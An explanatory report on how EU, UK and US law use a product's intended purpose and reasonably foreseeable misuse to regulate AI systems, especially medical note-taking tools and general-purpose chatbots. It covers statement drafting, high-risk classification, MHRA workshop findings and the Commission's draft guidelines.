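# Intended Use and Foreseeable Misuse of Dynamic AI Systems in High-Risk Settings

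## What are intended use and foreseeable misuse, and what depends on them?

The intended use of a product is what its maker means it to do, for whom and under what conditions. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside those limits that the maker could have expected from the way people ordinarily behave, such as standing on the top rung of a ladder. Product-safety law relies on both concepts. The maker writes down the intended use, identifies likely misuses, then designs, tests and labels the product so that it is acceptably safe under both. Medical device law follows this method, and so does the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the general AI law that entered into force in August 2024.

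The method relies on the assumption that a product will keep doing roughly what it did when its maker described it, which is often untrue of AI software. The maker may update the model every few weeks, and if the system takes typed or spoken requests, users can give it a new task with each one.

### The legal definitions

The laws differ mainly in what they count as evidence of the maker's intention. The AI Act, like other EU and UK law, uses the term "intended purpose". Article 3(12), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines this as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". A tool meant for a quiet clinic therefore arguably has a different purpose from the same tool meant for an emergency department. The provider's instructions, advertising and sales statements, and technical documentation determine the intended purpose,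 so a salesperson's promise can widen it.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction" with other systems, including other AI systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). This can include cases where no person has misbehaved, such as when a second program treats an AI-drafted note as though a doctor had written it.

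The EU Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) defines intended purpose very similarly in Article 2(12). Under that definition, a device's intended purpose depends on the label, the instructions, the promotional material and what the manufacturer specified in the clinical evaluation, the file of evidence that the device works in patients. Under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, it depends on the labelling, instructions and promotional materials.

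American law relies less on the maker's own words. Under 21 CFR 801.4, intended use means the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. The Food and Drug Administration can infer that intent from their claims, the design of the device, or the circumstances in which they distribute it. However, a firm's knowledge that clinicians use an authorised device for another purpose does not by itself make that purpose an intended use.

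ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, has a definition of misuse similar to the AI Act's. It covers use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The standard's notes add that this includes the behaviour of professionals as well as lay users, and that the misuse can be deliberate.

### Four kinds of use

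Suppose a hospital tool listens to a consultation, drafts the clinical note and suggests possible diagnoses. Its maker has had it authorised as a medical device for adult outpatients, on the basis that a doctor checks every draft before signing.

- **Intended use.** A doctor in an adult clinic reads the draft, corrects it and signs.
- **Foreseeable misuse.** The same doctor, forty minutes behind schedule, signs without reading.
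- **Off-label use.** A paediatrician who knows that the authorisation covers only adults uses the tool on a children's ward, judging that it will help.
- **Malicious use.** Someone in the billing office gets the tool to write up examinations that never took place.

These categories overlap because they rest on different tests. Foreseeability depends on what the maker could have expected, off-label status on the limits of an authorisation, and malice on the user's aim. A maker that sells to general hospitals can foresee use in the children's ward, and can probably foresee the billing fraud too.

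EU legislators have recently treated some deliberate abuse as foreseeable. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to providers whose system has that purpose. It also applies if the system produces such images as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place. When judging whether safeguards are adequate, providers must account for users who will try to bypass them. The rule covers one kind of harm and is hard to read as a general duty to anticipate every crime, but it shows that a malicious use can still be foreseeable.

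Only an authorised product can be used off-label, so the term does not apply to a plain dictation program that is not a medical device. Off-label use is common in medicine and sometimes good practice, and the American rule above allows for it. The AI Act is more restrictive. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, read Article 26(1) as requiring an organisation to use a high-risk system only as its provider intended, and the article has no exception for clinical judgement. A hospital that encouraged the paediatrician could therefore be following medical custom and still be in breach of the Act.

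### Providers and deployers

The AI Act divides responsibility between two main parties, the provider and the deployer. In the definitions that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, the provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

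Device law uses different names for these parties, and the terms do not correspond exactly. MDCG (2025), a set of answers from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board, equates the device "manufacturer" with the AI Act's "provider" but warns against equating "user" with "deployer". In the running example, the doctor who skips the reading is the user, but the hospital is the deployer and has the deployer's duties.

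A deployer can also become a provider. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists three ways this can happen under Article 25(1): putting its own name on a high-risk system, making a substantial modification to one, or changing the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The change of purpose worries lawyers because a company might do it by accident. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of a firm whose staff start screening CVs with Microsoft's Copilot after Microsoft has forbidden that use. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, called the rule a potential "massive time bomb". It is hard to say whether one employee's habit is enough to make the whole company a provider, and the Commission has said it will address Article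 25 in separate guidelines.

When the conversion happens, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system. Under the amended Article 25(2), it must still help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, a list of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

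### From the statement to the duties

Most of what the law requires of a provider follows, step by step, from the statement of intended use. The hospital tool illustrates these steps.

**Does the law apply?** MDCG describes medical device software as software that its maker intends, alone or in combination, to fulfil a medical purpose. The note-taking tool meets that description because it suggests diagnoses. If the suggestions were removed from both the product and its statement, the tool would only turn speech into tidy text and would probably not be a medical device, even if its speech recognition were unchanged.

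**Risk class.** Under Rule 11 of the EU device regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally starts at class IIa and moves up to IIb or III as the potential harm from a wrong decision increases. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess the device before sale. According to MDCG, medical AI is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. Most class I software therefore falls outside this route, as does a device that a hospital makes for its own use under the in-house exemption. High-risk status under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher medical device class.

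Outside regulated products, the Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses directly, including some in hiring, education and access to public services. For these systems, the described use mostly determines whether a system is classed as high-risk, though a listed system is exempt from that classification if it poses no significant risk.

The evidence a maker needs depends on the intended use. The clinical data must represent that use, and the training data must represent the intended patients. If the intended-use statement specifies adults, the maker needs adults in its test set and can leave children out. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that the appropriate level of accuracy under the AI Act depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art; the Act sets no numerical minimum. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) says in *Crafting an intended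 purpose* (2023) that a reader should be able to tell from a well-written statement the relevant state of the art, the level of risk and the evidence the maker will need.

The provider states the intended purpose in the instructions for use, along with the risks it can foresee from misuse. The deployer has to follow those instructions, so the provider's description of the purpose binds the deployer's staff. To the extent that the deployer controls the input data, it must also keep that data relevant and representative for the purpose.

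After release, the provider collects performance data, some of it from deployers, and checks that the system still complies, again judging it against the statement of intended use. Bad notes about children would show that somebody is using the tool on children, which the provider should want to know, even though they would not show that the tool fails at its stated job. The Digital Omnibus replaced a planned binding template for monitoring plans with a requirement that the Commission publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

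An obvious weakness is that the provider writes the description that determines its own obligations. The European Commission describes classification as the provider's responsibility, supervised by national authorities, though under its draft a disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's own marketing contradicted it. The Digital Omnibus gives the provider's description more weight in one respect. A component now has a "safety function" only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, so a system that serves solely for convenience or efficiency, in ways unrelated to safety, is not a safety component. But if a system's failure would endanger health and safety, it is a safety component whatever the provider intended. This seems to me the more important half of the amendment for people affected by the system.

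### Three sources of change

A statement written once can go out of date in at least three ways, and each involves a different party.

A model can change after release because the provider updates it or because it keeps learning in use. Its statement of intended use, such as "drafts notes for adult outpatients", can still be accurate even when the test results supporting it describe a version that is no longer in use. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) considers monitoring after release key to the continued compliance of high-risk devices that keep learning.

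A user may give the tool a new task. Suppose it has a text box for tidying up the note, and a doctor types in a question about the right dose for a child. If the underlying model is general-purpose, it may well answer. The software has not changed, so there is no new version to test, and the provider would have had to foresee the question.

A supplier may also change a component. For example, a company that sells a note-taking tool may rent its language model from another company, which then replaces it with a newer version. The company that wrote the statement did not make the change, and the hospital may never hear about it. The amended Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs in order to comply, and failing to do so can lead to a fine. Suppliers of free and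 open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The provision does not expressly require advance notice before a supplier replaces a model, so a careful provider would want that in the contract.

### The EU timetable

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow came late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties. It became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records. The main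 dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, medical devices included;
- 2 August 2030 for providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

Other systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so later copies of an unchanged product are also exempt. It helps less with software that changes every month, where how long it lasts will depend largely on what counts as "significant".

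The amending regulation kept medical devices in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act, where the Act's high-risk duties apply alongside device law. It moved machinery to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly and the sector's own law is to take over the requirements. Parliament had proposed the same move for medical devices, but the final compromise left it out, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Device makers instead got a new Article 2(13), which requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which AI Act duties it can limit because product law already gives equivalent protection.

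This may not last, because a separate Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 would move the device regulations to Section B after all. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) examines the proposal. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the Commission would write AI requirements into device law through implementing acts, and a device would go through only the device-law assessment. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote on the device-law reform in December. Even if the move goes through, the maker of the note-taking tool will still have to state an intended purpose, because the device regulation has its own definition of the term and its risk classes depend on it.

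## What must a statement of intended use contain?

MHRA's 2023 drafting guidance for medical software breaks the statement into four elements: the structure and function of the device, the intended population, the intended user and the intended environment. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators agree common guidance, divides much the same content into seven. Its *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), usually known as N81, lists the medical purpose, the condition, the patients, the users, the environment, the contraindications and the software's function. It also includes a sample statement with blanks to fill in. IMDRF offers these as considerations for manufacturers, not as a checklist or an interpretation of any country's law.

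Suppose the maker of the note-taking tool described earlier had written only "An AI assistant that helps clinicians document consultations and improve patient care" as its statement of intended use. Nearly every required element would be missing or too vague to test.

### Repairing a vague statement

**Function and inputs.** MHRA wants makers to describe what goes into the software, what comes out and what the user does next. The phrase "helps document" covers none of this. The tool takes in the audio of a consultation and, say, the patient's medication list, and produces a draft note and a list of possible diagnoses. IMDRF would class the list of diagnoses as a clinical interpretation, rather than a workflow recommendation (such as an extra test) or plain data (such as the volume of an organ).

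The statement must name the **condition or decision** the tool addresses. "Suggests possible diagnoses" is too broad because it could cover anything in medicine. MHRA's rule of thumb is that a claim should be testable. If the maker could not assemble clinical evidence or run a trial to support it, the intended purpose is probably unsuitable. No realistic trial covers every diagnosis an outpatient might have, so the maker here limits the tool to the causes of a cough that has lasted more than eight weeks. Grouping functions under a broad heading does not reduce the evidence required. In MHRA's example, a "patient triaging" product combines separate predictions of sepsis and cardiac arrest, and the maker needs evidence for every module.

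**Population.** If the maker does not specify a population, MHRA assumes the largest one possible, which for this tool would include newborns. In one of MHRA's invented examples, a maker describes an eye-scan product as "monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes", although the training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. MHRA's rewrite limits the statement to that group.

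In another example, the statement is specific but the evidence does not match it. The product helps general practitioners look for gall bladder cancer in adults aged 18 to 70. Its test data came from patients aged 43 to 79, more than 80% of them women. Specialist radiographers had scanned these patients at a single centre with one type of machine. The maker has to study how general practitioners use the product and narrow the age range to 45 to 75, and authorisation comes two years late.

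**User and training.** "Clinicians" could mean consultants or newly qualified nurses. MHRA asks for users' roles and responsibilities and, where safe operation depends on them, their qualifications, training and experience. For the risk assessment, IMDRF also asks whether the software lets new kinds of user do the task. The risks would differ between a nurse using this tool to run a cough clinic alone and a respiratory specialist using it.

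**Setting.** The setting includes the virtual environment as well as the room, so the maker should name the record systems and hardware the software needs. IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts as distinct devices. It also suggests asking whether noise or a poor network connection could affect the output, and both could easily affect a tool that relies on audio.

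MHRA calls a statement of intended use vague if it does not explain how the output should influence clinical decisions. IMDRF splits this into the timing of the output, its role alongside existing practice, and the software's degree of autonomy. Autonomy ranges from software whose output affects care without any user intervening to software whose output a clinician considers while making the decision.

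The reasoning for this element comes from IMDRF's account of software-specific risk. Software often harms people indirectly, through information that is wrong, late or missing, so IMDRF suggests counting a loss of effectiveness as a harm alongside injury. Because there is no broadly agreed method for calculating how often software will fail, IMDRF suggests setting the probability of failure to 1 and, where possible, estimating the probability of harm from other factors. If we assume failure, the tool will at some point offer a wrong diagnosis, and the patient's safety will depend heavily on how the doctor responds.

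**Exclusions.** In MHRA's usage, contraindications can rule out users and environments as well as patients. If the manufacturer lists none, MHRA assumes the widest application. The manufacturer must also document scenarios of foreseeable misuse while drafting the statement.

Put together, the repaired statement might read:

> This software is for use in respiratory outpatient clinics with patients aged 18 or over. It uses the audio of one consultation in English and the patient's current medication list to draft the clinical note, add codes for conditions named aloud, and list possible causes of a cough that has lasted more than eight weeks. Its users are respiratory doctors who have completed the maker's training. The doctor writes down a provisional diagnosis before opening the list of causes, and corrects the draft note before saving it. The software is not for emergency or inpatient care,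 or for consultations through an interpreter. It does not suggest causes of other symptoms, recommend treatments or doses, or order tests.

The statement determines which functions belong to the intended use. Whether a function makes the product a medical device is a separate question. For note-taking tools, MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026) answers it with nine worked examples, which the last column below applies.

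| Function | Within the statement? | Enough to make the product a device in Great Britain? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise what doctor and patient said | Yes | No |
| Match a condition named aloud to its clinical code | Yes | No |
| Draft a referral letter for the doctor to edit | No, letters are not mentioned | No |
| List possible causes of a long-lasting cough | Yes | Yes |
| List possible causes of chest pain | No | Yes |
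| Suggest a dose for a child | No | Yes |
| Order an X-ray without the doctor's confirmation | No | Yes |

The cough list would probably put the product in class IIa in Great Britain too, because the MHRA counts software as allowing "direct diagnosis" if its maker claims it supports a clinician in diagnostic tasks.

The promise to "improve patient care" also had to be removed. In one of MHRA's examples, a tool only summarises conversations, but its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". MHRA treats the tool as a device, although an identical tool without the claim is not one.

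Even a careful statement can omit relevant details. MHRA's own rewrite of the eye-scan statement specifies the users, the stage of disease and the compatible scanners. It also sets a minimum performance, requiring the software to detect at least 97% of cases and correctly clear at least 88% of people without the disease. But it leaves out whether the optometrists work in the community or in a hospital, although MHRA had just said that this would change the evidence required.

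IMDRF's seven elements also don't include how the software will change. That information goes in a longer software description, which covers who controls updates or learning and whether a change applies to one patient, one clinic or a whole country. Someone who reads only the statement of intended use may not be able to tell an adaptive system from a fixed one.

### The AI Airlock workshop

The wording of these statements was a main subject of a workshop MHRA held on 5 February 2026 as part of its AI Airlock, a "regulatory sandbox" in which the regulator and companies work through problems using real products. Participants came from MHRA, the National Health Service (NHS), the health-technology assessment body NICE, industry, clinical practice and universities, and included patient representatives. The PHG Foundation helped run the workshop and led the drafting of MHRA's report on it, *Insights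 from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. The report records participants' views and is expressly not an MHRA policy position.

The workshop had four aims:

- to discuss wording that separates medical from non-medical AI;
- to assess how a maker can provide evidence for an intended purpose;
- to identify early signs that a product's scope is expanding;
- to examine how features, integration and real-world use change that scope, and whether controls can contain drift and off-label use.

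Discussion covered only large language models, because all the candidate products used them.

Participants identified verbs that tend to imply a medical purpose: alleviate, analyse, assess, diagnose, estimate, evaluate, prescribe, reduce and screen. Nouns such as "disorder" and "syndrome" also tend to imply one, as do dosage changes, treatment changes and predictions of risk linked to a condition when the system outputs them. Participants did not think that single words could settle whether a purpose is medical. For example, advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinarily lifestyle advice, but they thought it could become medical advice when the listener is taking obesity medication.

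They also looked at how the model phrases its answers. They thought "You have this disease" indicated a medical device, while "You may have this disease" did not, because it leaves the decision to the user. This distinction looks fragile, because a maker could instruct a model to put "may" in every sentence without changing what users do next. Under existing MHRA guidance, which the same report summarises, even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the user is a layperson.

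The participants were firmer about disclaimers. They considered a line such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" insufficient, and thought a product's status should depend on its actual functionality and risks. In its July guidance, MHRA also rejects general disclaimers where the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, but it still defines the intended purpose by the maker's claims. Unintended outputs do not in themselves create a new intended purpose, though MHRA expects makers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose.

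### TORTUS and Numan

TORTUS is a note-taking tool built on a language model. It transcribes consultations, extracts the clinically relevant information and arranges it into notes and letters. Its maker had declared it a class I device, the lowest class. Workshop participants discussed when documentation becomes diagnostic or decision support, which would probably move the tool to a higher class. They found this hard to answer, partly because there are no established standards for benchmarking such tools.

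They were also concerned that closer integration with electronic health records could make errors more serious, and that doctors may check the tool's notes less carefully as it proves more accurate. The report calls this second problem a "reliance bias paradox". Good performance can therefore gradually undermine an intended use that depends on a doctor checking every draft.

Under MHRA's note-taking guidance, published on 29 July 2026, a tool is not a medical device if its maker intends it solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review, but it is if it suggests diagnoses or acts on its own. Based on the workshop's description, TORTUS's existing functions look closer to the first group, though its maker's claims would also affect its classification.

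The industry body techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) welcomed the clarity of the MHRA's decision. But the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that a summary is already a judgement, because the software selects what is important enough to include. Suppliers previously needed class I registration to join the NHS's registry of such tools, and the college fears that similar products will now face different rules depending on how their makers market them.

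The college's point about omissions is reasonable, because a summary that leaves out a patient's weight loss can influence a diagnosis without suggesting one. MHRA's examples rely on the clinician's review to catch such omissions, but workshop participants expected that review to weaken. NHS England's letter to hospitals, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), leaves users responsible for checking what the tools produce. It also tells boards to ensure their organisations understand each product's intended purpose and have a process for reviewing changes in functionality that could alter a product's regulatory status.

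Numan, a digital healthcare company, raised a similar question about a product that patients use themselves. The company offers its AI health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool and not as a medical device. A second system, Aegis, supports Nu with conversation and monitoring. Numan planned to have Nu give customers personalised, evidence-based explanations of their blood test results, and wanted to know whether this would make Nu a medical device.

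Participants thought the use of personal patient data was a key factor. They thought Nu would approach the boundary if it interpreted someone's own results to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or if Numan claimed that it did. But they could not tell from the existing rules whether telling a user that they are anaemic, rather than that they have low iron, amounts to direct diagnosis. A doctor reading a TORTUS note can at least compare it with the consultation, but a customer reading Nu's explanation may have nothing to check it against.

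For products near the boundary, participants proposed a "Disqualification Statement", in which the maker would publish its reasons for saying that the product is not a medical device and explain how it prevents the gradual addition of new functions. MHRA would not enforce these statements, because the products fall outside device law, and it would have no duty to monitor the products after release. A hospital could still compare a published statement with what the product does after each update. However, the statement is a weak safeguard, since the maker faces no penalty under device law if it is wrong.

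### Structured formats

Omissions are easy to miss in a statement written as free prose. If it doesn't mention children, a reader cannot tell whether the maker deliberately excluded them or never considered them. Regulators also cannot easily search a thousand such statements. Several research groups have therefore designed forms with fixed fields.

The simplest statement of intended use has five elements: domain, purpose, capability, user and subject. In *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be*, Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2023) analysed the high-risk uses in Annex III of the draft AI Act and concluded that these five were enough to identify them. In their example, a police authority (user) working in law enforcement (domain) applies behaviour analysis (capability) to assess the past criminal behaviour (purpose) of suspects (subject), and the system is very likely high-risk. If any of the five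 changes, the classification should be revisited. "User" here means the organisation that deploys the system, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) uses "deployer" when it restates the scheme.

The same five fields can describe what a system was actually used for. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies them to 1,901 AI incidents. For a general-purpose system, the domain is that of the particular use, so invented citations in a court filing come under the administration of justice. Recording intended and actual uses in the same format would make them easier to compare.

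For a clinical tool, though, five fields are too few. The repaired statement would list healthcare, documentation and diagnosis, speech and text processing, a hospital, and adult patients. The entries would be the same if a doctor signed every draft without reading it, so the scheme cannot distinguish the intended use from its most obvious misuse. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) sets out the successor vocabulary, which fills some of the gap by adding the type of place where people use the system, seven levels of automation and six types of human involvement. The vocabulary also distinguishes the person who interacts with the system from the deployer. *Extracting ODRL Policies from Business Process Models* (2026) describes a related format, AIUP, which records intended and precluded uses in machine-readable form.

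Use case cards record more of what happens during use. *Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2024) adapts a standard method that software engineers use to diagram how people interact with a program. Each card pairs a diagram with a table. The table covers the context and scope of use, the main user, other people affected, the normal sequence of steps, what happens when a step fails, and "open issues", which include foreseeable misuse. Other fields record the type of product, the application area and whether the system is a safety component, because these affect its legal risk level.

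The main example is a phone app that describes a scene aloud to a blind user. Filling in the card showed that the app's ability to recognise the user's friends brought it under remote biometric identification, a high-risk area in the draft Act. A provider that wanted a low-risk product would have to remove that function. A one-line description such as "helps blind people understand their surroundings" would have omitted the function that made the app high-risk.

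| Element | Five concepts | Use case card | IMDRF sample statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function and inputs | Capability only | Sequence of steps | Inputs and outputs |
| Condition or decision | Purpose | Scope | Purpose and condition |
| People affected | Subject | Stakeholders | Patient population |
| User | Deploying organisation | Person who starts the task | Intended users |
| Setting | Sector | Context of use | Environment |
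| Influence on the decision | None | Partly, through the steps | Role in workflow and final decision |
| Exclusions | None | Open issues | Contraindications |

None of the three has a separate field for the user's training, which MHRA asks for where safe use depends on it.

The evidence that the cards work is limited. Hupont and colleagues asked 11 people to assess three completed examples. On five-point scales, respondents rated the cards 4.09 on average for ease of understanding and 3.82 for help in judging risk under the Act. Five of the 11 thought an important field was missing, and some could not tell the "system" from its "use cases". All 11 already worked on EU digital policy, and none had to fill in a card for their own product.

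## Can a provider rule out high-risk uses by saying so?

A provider can write a complete statement of intended use and then sell the product for something else. For example, a company's terms of service might forbid customers to use its general-purpose chatbot for hiring decisions or medical diagnosis. But its website shows a recruiter pasting in forty CVs and asking for the best five, and a parent asking what is causing a child's rash.

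A regulator could determine a chatbot's purpose from what the provider has declared, in which case the terms of service would carry a lot of weight. Alternatively, the regulator could infer the purpose from the design, the marketing and what the company knows about its customers' behaviour. The terms would then be one piece of evidence among several, and not a strong one.

EU law relies more on stated purpose and American law more on inferred purpose, but both consider advertising, which narrows the difference. They differ more over actual use. The European Commission expects the provider to classify a system before release, so what customers later do with it is not part of the test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can treat a company's knowledge of actual use as evidence of intended use, within the limit described earlier for clinicians' use of authorised devices.

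### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. In paragraphs 10 to 13, on intended purpose, the Commission wants providers to describe a system's functions clearly enough to leave no ambiguity about its scope, and to describe every context of use. A system can be high-risk because of any of its purposes, not only the main one. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that helps calculate a bank's capital requirements is still high-risk if scoring individuals' credit is also among its purposes.

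Paragraph 12 covers products like the chatbot. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Stating an exclusion, for example in the terms of service, is not enough if the provider's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promotes the excluded use. Limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials. The Commission counts contracts and usage policies among these materials, although Article 3(12) names neither.

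Applied to hiring, the draft would probably produce these results:

- The company sells the chatbot "for any task at work" and never mentions hiring. The chatbot is high-risk.
- The terms forbid hiring decisions, but the website shows the recruiter and the forty CVs. It is high-risk.
- The terms forbid hiring decisions, and the website promises help with any task without mentioning recruitment. It is probably high-risk, because the limit appears in only one document, but the draft leaves room for argument about how much silence counts as inconsistency.
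- The terms, website, manual and sales material all exclude ranking job applicants, and the chatbot declines when a user asks. It is not high-risk on this ground.

The Commission's example about elections shows why the refusal in the last case matters. The Commission would not treat a general-purpose system as intended to influence voters if it has sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot telling users that it cannot give voting advice. It would also not treat a chatbot as intended for that purpose if it gives only neutral facts, such as how to register. The product's behaviour therefore counts as evidence of its purpose, alongside the provider's documents.

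Paragraph 12 of the draft is hard to reconcile with paragraph 10. In paragraph 10, the Commission repeats that reasonably foreseeable misuse is, by definition, outside the intended purpose, but in paragraph 12 it uses foreseeability as a reason to count a use as part of that purpose. The two are consistent only if the classification depends on how credibly the provider has excluded the use. The recruiter's CV ranking is then an intended use unless the company has credibly excluded it, in which case it is misuse. This matters because the Act's duty to manage the risks of foreseeable misuse applies only to providers of high-risk systems. A company that credibly excludes hiring may therefore have no such duty towards the applicants whom recruiters rank anyway.

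A company contesting its classification could also quote paragraph 77. There the Commission equates "intended to be used" with the purpose "as defined by the provider", and concludes that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its purpose does not include a listed use. A court might prefer this narrower reading because Article 3(12) itself refers to what the provider specified. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

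Makers of regulated products cannot get a lower risk classification by choosing a different assessment procedure either. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. The Commission would still treat such a product as needing outside assessment, so it could be high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) calls this interpretation expansive and expects it to bring substantially more systems into the high-risk category.

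The draft is probably still the latest version. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026 after an extension, and the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists no final version among official developments as of 24 November. The final text will have to account for the Digital Omnibus, which changed the definition of a safety component after the draft came out.

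### Human review

A provider may allow a sensitive use on condition that a person checks the result, instead of forbidding it. This does little to change the classification. The Commission considers the intended purpose the only thing that decides whether a system falls under Annex III, and human review does not change the purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot also use it to avoid that classification.

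The human's role can help a provider that claims the exemption in Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the "filter". A system qualifies if its intended task is one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- improving the result of finished human work, such as the style of a judgment that a judge has already drafted;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
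- preparing for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim.

The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. Software that scores or ranks its inputs, or labels them "useful" and "less useful", does more than a procedural task. A system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal aspects such as their health or performance at work, can never use the filter. The provider itself decides whether the filter applies, but it must document its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can re-examine the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

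The Commission's recruitment examples show fairly clearly where the boundary lies. Software that organises information from CVs into a searchable database is exempt, as is software that checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register. Software that produces a list of the "top 5 candidates" is high-risk even if recruiters can override it. So is a background-check tool that sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk. The Commission notes that human review is formally part of that process, but that in practice the tool's output heavily influences who advances.

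A tool that helps candidates improve their own CVs is outside the high-risk category because the employer has no control over it. The same chatbot could therefore be outside the category when an applicant asks it how to improve a CV, but inside when a recruiter asks it to assess the same CV.

### Combined and agentic systems

A provider might also try to split a high-risk system into harmless parts. The Commission would assess the parts together if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. One of its examples is software for judges that extracts facts from claims, searches for similar past cases and suggests text for the decision. The extraction module could be exempt by itself, but not as part of this system. A component is exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence individual decisions.

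The same rule also applies to agentic systems, which plan and carry out linked actions. Suppose a recruitment agent collects CVs from an inbox, converts them into a table, scores them and books interviews. The conversion and the booking would probably each be exempt as separate products, but the scoring makes the whole chain high-risk.

When one company designs the chain of actions, it is clear enough who intended its purpose. This is less clear when a general office agent with access to email, a spreadsheet and a calendar assembles the same chain itself, as it might after a one-sentence request from a recruiter. The Commission requires the linked actions to serve an "intended high-risk purpose", so whether the chain qualifies again depends on how the provider presented the agent. A company that advertises an agent for any office task would be in a weak position under paragraph 12.

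### Objective intent and the American exemptions

Under the FDA's "objective intent" test, a firm's advertising or design can outweigh its disclaimer. The test limits the use of a firm's knowledge of how people use its product as evidence of intent, but this limit is narrow because it does not mention consumers who type their symptoms into a product the FDA has never reviewed.

Congress has taken some software out of the definition of a device altogether. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

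- it does not process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional;
- the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The exemption depends partly on the maker's intention and partly on features an inspector can check, such as whether the software shows the reasons for its recommendations. It does not cover software that gives recommendations to patients.

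The FDA relaxed its policy on this exemption in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, did not qualify. Under the 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The Cures Act also excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA has a broader policy of leaving low-risk wellness products alone, but the boundary can be hard to draw, as the case of WHOOP shows. WHOOP sells a wrist sensor that estimates blood pressure, and presented the estimates as wellness information. In a July 2025 warning letter to the company, the FDA came close to judging the product by its function alone, on the grounds that estimating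 blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high and low blood pressure.

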